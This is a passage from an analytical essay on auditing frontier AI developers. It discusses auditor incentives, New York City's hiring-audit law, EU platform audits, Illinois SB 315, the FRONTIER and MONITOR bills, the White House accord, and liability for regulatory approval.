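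However, losing a licence costs an auditor only the value of its future business. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients, each worth $5 million in future fees, and an honest report would lose it one of them. If it hides the problem and the regulator finds out, it loses all *n*. By the same calculation as before, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is at least 1/*n*, which is 10% with ten clients and a third with three. An IVO with a single client loses no more by being caught lying than by reporting honestly. The July bill requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years to hire an IVO, so most IVOs would probably have very few such clients.

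Regulators may also hesitate to revoke a licence when they have few auditors to choose from. Arthur Andersen gave up its US auditing business in 2002 after a criminal conviction over Enron (the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later), leaving four very large accounting firms. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, they agreed to defer the charges, and many observers thought they were afraid of leaving only three firms. If only three IVOs could audit frontier models, closing one might leave a developer without an auditor for months.

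Penalties for individuals avoid some of this trouble. The July bill would require an IVO's lead partner to sign each report and certify that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. A regulator could ban a partner who knowingly signed a false report and let the firm's other staff continue under closer inspection. The ban would end the partner's career even if the IVO had only one client, so it is a stronger threat than revoking the licence of a firm the government needs.

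## What has to follow from an audit finding

An auditor who could lose their career over a false report has good reason to report faults honestly, but usually can't repair the system, take it off the market or compensate anyone. In Bovens's terms, an audit informs the forum, the body the developer answers to, which still has to question and judge the developer. If an audit finds a fault and nobody acts on it, the developer learns about the fault but doesn't have to answer for it.

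### Who has to act, and how

A finding should reach someone with both the power and the duty to act on it. The triage regulator may have had the power to question the developer, but if its only duty was to store reports, it broke no rule by leaving this one unread. A safety officer at the hospital might have had a duty to protect patients but no authority to switch the assistant off.

A law can attach at least five consequences to a finding, and different people should be able to trigger them:

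| Consequence | Who should be able to trigger it | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The auditor, after giving the developer a fixed time to comment | Hospitals learn that nobody tested the assistant on children |
| Correction by a deadline | The auditor, by reporting the fault, with the regulator enforcing the deadline | The developer blocks patients under 18, or tests the assistant on them |
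| Fine | The regulator, with a right of appeal to a court | The developer pays if it misses the deadline or hid the limit |
| Withdrawal | The deployer for its own use, the regulator for the whole market | The hospital stops using the assistant on children |
| Compensation | Injured people, through a court or a public fund | The family receives money for the child's care |

The auditor shouldn't set fines, because a private firm would then both provide the evidence and decide the penalty. Injured people need their own route to compensation, because a regulator has other priorities and might settle a case without consulting them.

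The hospital should be able to act before any regulator does. Suppose it uses the assistant for 20 children a day and one recommendation in 100 is dangerously wrong. If the developer has 30 days to fix the problem, the assistant would make about six dangerous errors in that time. The developer may need the 30 days, but the hospital should stop using the assistant on children the day it learns of the problem.

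If every bad finding brings a penalty, though, developers will have more reason to hide evidence and ask for narrow audits. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing mainly what a developer does after the finding. It might fine a developer heavily for concealing a fault, but not fine one that discloses the fault and repairs it on time. This leniency shouldn't extend to compensation, since a prompt repair doesn't undo earlier injuries.

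### New York City's hiring law

The most closely studied AI audit mandate is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if each tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

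The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, so publication is the only consequence the law attaches to the finding itself.

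Even publication was rare. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and 124 of the 391 had no open jobs in the city at the time. Of the 267 that did, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

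Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures don't show how many broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. If a recruiter at one says she weighs the software's score equally with the interview, her company needs no audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

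An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It weakens enforcement, which relies on complaints, because applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit without knowing whether one was required.

Employers with bad results also have a financial reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If publishing a low ratio would raise an employer's chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by five percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Hiding the audit is then cheaper unless the chance of paying a full year's fine is above about 18%. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer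 posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

### Power and duty in different hands

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law. Interviewees familiar with the city's drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the law's scope. Most of the auditors liked its aims but did not think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

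The interviews also show that the law places the duty to act on employers, who often lack the power to do so. They must obtain the audit, but most lease their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data and control changes to the software. The law places no duty on vendors, so auditors had to persuade them to cooperate. One auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed they were split about evenly, like the national population. An audit based on that assumption is a poor measure of how the tool treats women.

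Public authorities had a similar problem. DCWP could punish an employer for failing to publish an audit, but not for a low ratio. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate discrimination, but employers did not have to send it their audits, and the city kept no central collection of them for the commission to search. Applicants couldn't sue under Local Law 144 itself, so someone rejected by a biased tool had to prove their case under other discrimination laws.

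The published audits were also weaker evidence than they looked. In Wright and colleagues' sample, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and they vary independently, an audit with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

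Missing data could hide more disparities. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women pass a screening tool, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's pass rate would be 270 / 1,200 = 22.5% and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this deliberately extreme assumption and calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

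Some audits included no real applicants. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. The regulator would have had good reason to reject such an audit, but it seems to have examined few audits closely.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. DCWP also relies on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools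 never reached DCWP.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so in this case an audit finding reached a body that could act on it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The added staff could catch more bad audits, but they couldn't fine an employer for a low ratio unless the city changed the law.

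Local Law 144 has done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, and some auditors said that their work had led clients to discuss responsible use of AI for the first time. It is unknown whether applicants have benefited, since the recruiters who replace a tool may be more biased than the tool was.

### Which audits lead to change

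New York's experience fits a wider pattern. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and government bodies. They found that only some audits led to consequences such as a changed product, a fine or a ban. Journalists' investigations had the most visible effect, while academic work often had none.

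Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what happens before and after the testing. Effective auditors tended to name a particular product and company, focus on a specific harm, and make concrete demands. They also worked with the people affected and told the public what they found. The timing of the audit and whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company mattered less.

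Journalists and campaigners can't fine anyone, but their findings have often reached people who can impose consequences. Reporting on Facebook's housing advertisements contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required the company to stop using one of its targeting tools. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

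The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit of its own product and decided what the audit would cover. It later announced changes, including that it would stop analyzing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

The evidence is biased because a newspaper publicises its successes, while a consultant's client may fix a fault without telling anyone. Confidential audits may therefore achieve more than the review could detect. But the public can't rely on improvements it can't check, and a company can ignore a confidential finding without anyone outside knowing.

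### Audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. An auditor who finds a failing must recommend fixes and a timetable. Within a month, the platform must state in writing what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and propose an alternative. The European Commission receives the documents and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law.

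The platform can't ignore a bad finding, and the finding reaches the Commission, which has real power but no duty to open a case whenever an auditor reports a failing. Although the law describes these auditors as independent, Birhane and colleagues class them as internal because the platform hires them, and argue that this makes rules on auditors' conduct and outside reporting especially important.

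Platforms released the first audit reports in late 2024, and in many of them auditors concluded that the platform had failed at least some of its duties. Penalties are hard to trace to those conclusions. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023, before the first round of audits was complete. Two years later it fined X €120 million, partly over the misleading design of its "verified" accounts. The Commission is evidently willing to punish a platform, but it didn't need an audit to start that case.

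### Who may redact a report

Platforms must publish their audit reports within three months of receiving them. They may first remove confidential information and anything that could weaken their security, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission still gets the full text, with the platform's reasons for the removals. This is sensible for the regulator, but other readers have to trust that the cuts were fair.

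A redacted report can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose the triage developer removed the description of the test sample as a trade secret and left the sentence "The auditor found no dangerous errors." A hospital could not then learn that the sample included only adults. Redaction also affects people who never use the product. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that undisclosed reports hold back public knowledge of auditing standards, which is a serious problem in a field with few agreed methods.

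Some secrecy is justified, because a report might include patients' records, a technique that competitors could copy, or instructions for defeating a safeguard that the developer hasn't yet repaired. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are much weaker reasons, because the people who could embarrass or sue the company may be the ones it has harmed. The developer could propose cuts, the auditor could object, and the regulator could decide. No one should be able to remove the audit's scope, its conclusion or the list of unrepaired faults. Material cut for security should be restored once the developer has fixed the weakness.

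The best argument against compulsory publication is that it discourages candour. Employers in New York had to publish figures that applicants could use against them in court, and many may have avoided the audit or hidden it as a result. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally protects such communications from disclosure to an opponent. This is reasonable advice for employers that want to find and fix mistakes, but it can also keep a rejected applicant from learning what the review found.

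It seems better to require every company that uses such a tool to register it and send the full audit to a public authority than to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for what they disclose. A safe harbour would take evidence away from the people who most need it. Mandatory reporting would make hiding a bad result riskier, and companies that repaired their faults promptly could still receive lower fines.

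### What the injured family could obtain

The child's parents may have trouble getting the triage audit report. If the report is private, they will probably need to sue before they can demand a copy, and the developer may argue that parts of it are privileged or contain trade secrets. A judge can often protect trade secrets by letting the family's lawyers and experts read the report without making it public. If the regulator's copy is open to public requests, the parents might get it without suing, though probably with passages redacted.

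The parents could use the full report to show that the developer knew about the adults-only limit, and to ask whether the hospital had received the appendix. But the report doesn't cover what the assistant recommended for their child. To prove that the recommendation caused the injury, they would need the hospital's records of the child's visit and a doctor's opinion on whether earlier treatment would have helped.

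The parents may also want to know why nobody stopped the hospital from using the assistant on children, and to make sure that it doesn't happen to another family. The report can partly explain why nobody stopped it. For the rest, they would need a court or regulator that can question the developer and the hospital, and must give the family its reasons if it decides to do nothing.

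## Laws and bills that make developers use private auditors

A regulator can question a developer properly only if its staff understand the answers, and governments struggle to hire people who do. Some recent laws and bills therefore require developers to hire private auditors to do the detailed checking.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The best-known theory behind these schemes comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to voters. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose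 which one. Each regulator would work out its own rules and methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers that joined and kept their certificates would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. California considered a similar bargain in the first version of SB 813 but dropped it.

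Both schemes are meant to make regulation faster and more expert. A private regulator can pay the salaries that AI engineers expect, and it can change its tests the same week a new kind of model appears, while a legislature may need a year or more. Competition should also reward regulators that find cheaper ways to achieve the same safety.

But a developer can also save money by choosing a more lenient regulator. Suppose two regulators charge the same fee, but the strict one requires safeguards costing $20 million a year and the lenient one requires only $5 million worth. A developer that cares only about cost will choose the lenient one, and the strict one will have to relax its rules or lose its clients. Credit rating agencies competed for the banks' business in much the same way before the 2007 financial crisis.

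Hadfield and Clark reply that the government watches the results, so a lenient regulator will lose its licence. This is a good reply when harm is common enough to count. For example, a government could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two regulators within months. The reply is weaker for catastrophes. Suppose the government tolerates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe per developer, and a lenient regulator lets the chance rise to 5% for each of its four clients. The probability that all four get through three years without a catastrophe is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so the regulator would probably have no catastrophes on its record when its licence came up for renewal.

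The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as how often hired attackers get past a developer's safeguards. It would then need staff who could tell a hard test from an easy one, and these are the people it had trouble hiring. So a regulatory market reduces the expertise a government needs, but the government still needs enough to judge the private regulators' methods.

### The Illinois law

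Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

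The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act, and counts only harm that a model contributes to in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

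The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that month will have very little conduct to examine.

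The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the act's section on frameworks. The framework must cover ten listed topics, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, and the developer must have done what the framework said it would. The developer must also have published a report with each new model and made no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. This last check is valuable because it could expose a safety officer who signs off on releases but can't delay them.

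Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, and the act includes no cooling-off period for staff who move between the two. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the field has hardly any.

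The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if these offices ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. An official who suspects that a company has redacted too much would need another legal means of getting the missing passages. The European Commission, by contrast, gets the full text of audits of very large platforms.

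A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement faces a civil penalty, with a maximum of $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, so the penalty matters less than the publicity. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws might.

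### Compliance and adequacy

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported documents to independent verification. This is right, but the auditor only checks whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote.

The Illinois act requires developers to describe their risk thresholds but sets no minimum for how strict these must be. Suppose two developers test whether their models can help an amateur plan a cyberattack. One promises in its framework not to release a model that succeeds in more than 5% of the tests, and the other sets its limit at 50%. The first then releases a model that succeeded in 8%, and the second releases one that succeeded in 40%. An auditor would have to report that the first developer broke its framework, but the second could get a clean report even though its model succeeded five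 times as often.

The penalties make this worse. A developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, or to make promises too vague for anyone to show they were broken, such as "We will apply appropriate safeguards."

There is still a good argument for starting with compliance. An auditor needs criteria, and a company's public promises provide some, so the state doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Before such audits, outsiders mostly had to take the company's word that it followed its framework. Publishing the frameworks also lets anyone compare them, so the developer with the 50% limit would have to defend it. But it is a serious mistake to take a clean compliance report to mean that a model is safe, and developers have little reason to correct readers who do.

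### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require both kinds of check. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The audit rules are mostly copied from the Illinois law. Unlike that law, the bill has a revenue threshold low enough to cover a young company that has raised billions from investors but sold very little.

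The largest developers would need this audit and would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. In the cyberattack example, the compliance auditor would report that the second developer respected its 50% limit, and the IVO would have to judge whether 50% was sensible. The IVO would also assess risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

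This is close to a regulatory market. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the IVO independent of the AI industry. The developer would then choose among the licensed IVOs. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary and does not expressly stop a developer from changing IVOs after a harsh report. The main worry about regulatory markets therefore applies here, although the Under Secretary could write a rule against such changes.

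Other parts of the bill are considerably stronger than what auditors have now. The IVO would have a right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. It would send that report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. By contrast, OpenAI was able to comment on the tone of METR and Redwood's investigation before anyone outside saw it.

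After that, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what repairs it planned. The IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those repairs were enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If the IVO later learned that its earlier conclusion was wrong, it would have seven days to say so in a new report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the backchecks in Gujarat.

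Besides vouching for each report's accuracy, the IVO's lead partner would certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. An IVO could hire specialists for part of the work, such as testing a model's knowledge of virology. The specialists would have the same duties as the IVO for that part, but the IVO would stay fully responsible for the whole assessment. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, because the partner who signs couldn't later blame the specialists.

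### Imminent danger

If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Breaking an order could cost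 up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

The Secretary would be allowed to act on a referral but not required to. The bill requires the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, but not for ignoring an IVO's warning. A Secretary who feared slowing down an American company could do nothing, and the public might not find out until after a disaster. Requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days would be an easy improvement.

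The bill is also unclear about what counts as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present even if the disaster is years away, so an IVO might have to refer nearly every serious weakness. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, as people usually do. An IVO might then not have to refer a model with inadequate protections against misuse if no attack seemed close. The developer would still have to reply to the IVO, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to. But the bill's list of fines doesn't clearly cover a developer that describes its planned repairs honestly and then never makes them. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and much of the bill's force would depend on those rules.

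### Whether benefits outweigh the risk

An IVO judging adequacy needs a standard, and the bill supplies one. Risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, the model passes when

*B* > *p* × *H*.

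For a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 5%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 2% would pass the model, and one that estimated it at 8% would fail it. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell 2% from 8%, so two honest and competent IVOs could easily disagree. A developer would have a reason to hire the one with the lower estimate.

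Even with perfect estimates, the test would allow some avoidable risks. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%, so the expected harm is $10 billion, and the model's benefits are large enough to pass easily. A $100 million safeguard would halve the chance, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Under negligence law, the developer would probably have to buy the safeguard, because it costs far less than the harm it prevents. Under the bill's definition, the developer's existing measures are already acceptable, because the definition compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, not the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent. The definition also implies that a developer may take greater risks with a more useful model.

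Another objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The developer's shareholders and customers could receive most of the $50 billion, while a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model. If those who expose others to a serious risk owe them evidence that it is acceptable, showing that somebody else will profit does little to meet that obligation. A defender of the test could reply that society accepts roads and medicines on similar grounds, and that banning all catastrophic risk would mean banning frontier models. That is a good reason to weigh benefits, but it would be fairer to require every reasonable precaution first and then weigh benefits against the remaining risk.

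An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which is a job more for economists than for people who test safeguards. Most of the evidence would come from the developer.

### The revised bill and the states

The July version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for frontier-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had passed it in time, Illinois's audit requirement might never have taken effect.

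Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026). It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. It has not become law.

Leaving state laws in place seems right while nobody knows which kind of audit works. Illinois could discover that compliance audits achieve little, and another state could try something stricter. But a developer might need several audits of much the same thing, and Levi and colleagues already describe the state laws as a patchwork. Illinois has partly dealt with this by letting its emergency management agency designate a federal law whose requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent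 to the state's own. Developers can then comply with that law instead.

The lack of binding standards is more worrying. If Congress doesn't decide how much risk is too much, the developer or an auditor the developer pays will.

### The White House deadline

Developers may have auditors well before any of these laws requires it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). One of its four commitments is to independent audits. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is following up on the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

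On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, and the White House published them in a statement on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears on the December list in its place.)

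The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might be expected to audit against. As Stan points out, the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The list of deadlines also doesn't define the scope of the audits, give the auditors a right of access, or set a date for publishing anything. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a small, confidential review.

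Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitments are morally binding in that a promise creates a duty, and a company that breaks a public promise can fairly be blamed. In Bovens's terms, the task force could act as a forum by asking each company for its auditor's name and scope, and by criticising any company without an auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The accord gives the task force no penalty to impose on a company that misses the deadline, and the administration has shown little interest in regulation. The deadline could still be useful if it makes companies work out contracts and access arrangements a year before Illinois requires them.

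### OpenAI's support and the case against it

Besides signing the accord, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI on 2 June 2026, four days after the Illinois bill passed both houses. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that the blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that same week. Khan observes that Washington was searching for an approach when a frontier developer offered it a full framework.

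One objection is that a company that helps to write the rules can favour duties it already meets, and that large developers can bear costs that smaller rivals can't. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A single federal law can also be weaker than the strictest state law it replaces. The deeper objection, raised in the title of the AI Frontiers essay on developers hiring their own referees, is that the company being audited is still the private auditor's customer.

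These criticisms justify reading a rule's details carefully, but not rejecting it because OpenAI supports it. Companies sometimes support regulation because they worry about the risks or want competitors to meet the same costs. A better test of a developer's support is whether it would accept the parts that limit its control, such as letting a public body choose its auditor and letting the government read the report before the developer's lawyers comment on it. A developer that accepted both would give up most of what the critics complain about.

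### Who owes what to whom

The schemes differ most in what they require after the developer has hired somebody:

| Scheme | The developer owes | The auditor owes | The public authority owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The government: buying oversight from a licensed regulator and following its rules | The government: achieving the outcomes it set | The public: choosing the outcomes and removing regulators that miss them |
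| Private governance | Nothing, unless it joins; then it must meet the private body's standards | The government: certifying honestly, or losing its licence | The public: checking the private bodies |
| Illinois law | The state: a yearly audit. The public: a redacted report | The developer: a signed report on compliance | No stated duty to act on the report |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), compliance audit | The government: a yearly audit. The public: a redacted report | The developer: a signed report on compliance | No stated duty to act on the report |
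| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), IVO | The IVO: access and a prompt reply. The public: a redacted report | The government and the developer: a certified report on adequacy, and a warning within 72 hours of finding imminent danger | The public: licensing and overseeing IVOs, but no stated duty to act on a warning |
| White House accord | The administration: a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Whatever its contract with the developer requires | Nothing stated |

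People whom a model might harm appear in the table only as members of the public. Illinois gives them no right to sue over breaches of the act, although it doesn't change their other legal rights. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made it very hard for them to sue an IVO.

A more practical weakness in the right-hand column is that neither the Illinois act nor the July bill expressly orders anyone to read the audit reports. The Illinois act does order officials to review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits, and the July bill has a similar rule. But the regulator in the triage case, which filed the auditor's report unopened, would have broken no express rule in either. Legislators could fix this by adding one sentence that requires a named official to read each audit report and tell the developer, in writing and by a fixed date, what has to change.

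## Proposals that rely on public authorities, embedded evaluators or insurers

If a developer needs an official's permission to release a model, the official has to at least make a decision, whereas under the Illinois law a developer can carry on even if nobody reads its audit report. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. Several bills from the following months would give public authorities a larger role by requiring permission for a release or placing evaluators inside companies. A separate proposal relies on insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk.

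### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release reprinted by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would conduct the assessments, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

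In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed that the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. That draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the MONITOR Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

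A public authority that approves a release must answer for that decision, because it has seen evidence and could have kept the product off the market. The developer remains as responsible as before, since it built the model and chose to release it, but it can now argue that the government looked at the evidence and agreed.

US courts have accepted regulatory approval as a defense for some products and rejected it for others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician sue a drug company after an injection cost her an arm, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The main difference was that Congress had expressly overridden conflicting state requirements for medical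 devices but not for drugs. A bill that requires approval for AI models should therefore state whether approval protects the developer. It would be best to treat approval as evidence that doesn't decide the case, as California does with audits.

Injured people may find it harder to make the government pay. US law generally bars lawsuits over officials' discretionary judgements, which would probably include a judgement that a model is safe enough. The bar does not apply when officials ignore a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family claimed that the government had licensed it without getting test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. A specific duty in an approval law, such as a duty to check which patients the tests covered, could therefore help an injured family more than a general duty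 to protect the public.

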